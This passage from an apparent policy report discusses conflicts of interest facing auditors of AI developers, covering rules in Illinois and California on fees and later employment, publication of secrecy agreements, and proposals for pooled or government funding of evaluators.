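Illinois and California both forbid paying an auditor according to the audit's result. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but auditors still want to be hired again. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the work for five years. The auditor earns $1 million in the first year whether its report is critical or favourable, but loses the other $4 million if the developer responds to a critical report by hiring someone else. X changed auditors after its first DSA audit,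 which was critical. It may have had innocent reasons, but the rules would have let it look for a more lenient auditor.

The prospect of a job at the audited company can create a similar conflict. An earlier version of California's registration bill would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The CalMatters summary of the final law describes a narrower rule, which forbids auditors to seek or accept a job there while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply as soon as the audit ended, unless another rule prevented it. But the field has few experts, and a long ban would lead some of them to refuse to become auditors.

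Secrecy agreements also affect independence. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign them, but want the agreements made public so that readers know what an auditor was not free to reveal. Publishing them would take almost no resources and could be done before anyone agrees on criteria.

Anthropic has proposed a larger change. In its June 2026 framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, the company suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would also generally be free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information. Fathom describes a framework with pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

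A pool could work much like the fee that pays for FASB. Each large developer might pay a levy based on its revenue, and an independent office would use the money to pay auditors, whom it would assign for fixed terms. A developer that disliked a report could complain but could not dismiss the auditor. The office would also need the power to reject an auditor with other ties to the developer, such as a consulting contract.

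Pooled funding would be harder to arrange for ordinary companies. There are only a few frontier developers, but thousands of businesses use AI to hire staff or answer customers, and a central office could not easily choose an auditor for each of them. Rules on fees and jobs, backed by random inspections, are probably more realistic for those businesses. Even among frontier developers, the companies paying the levy would have reason to keep it small, and the auditors would depend on whoever ran the pool.
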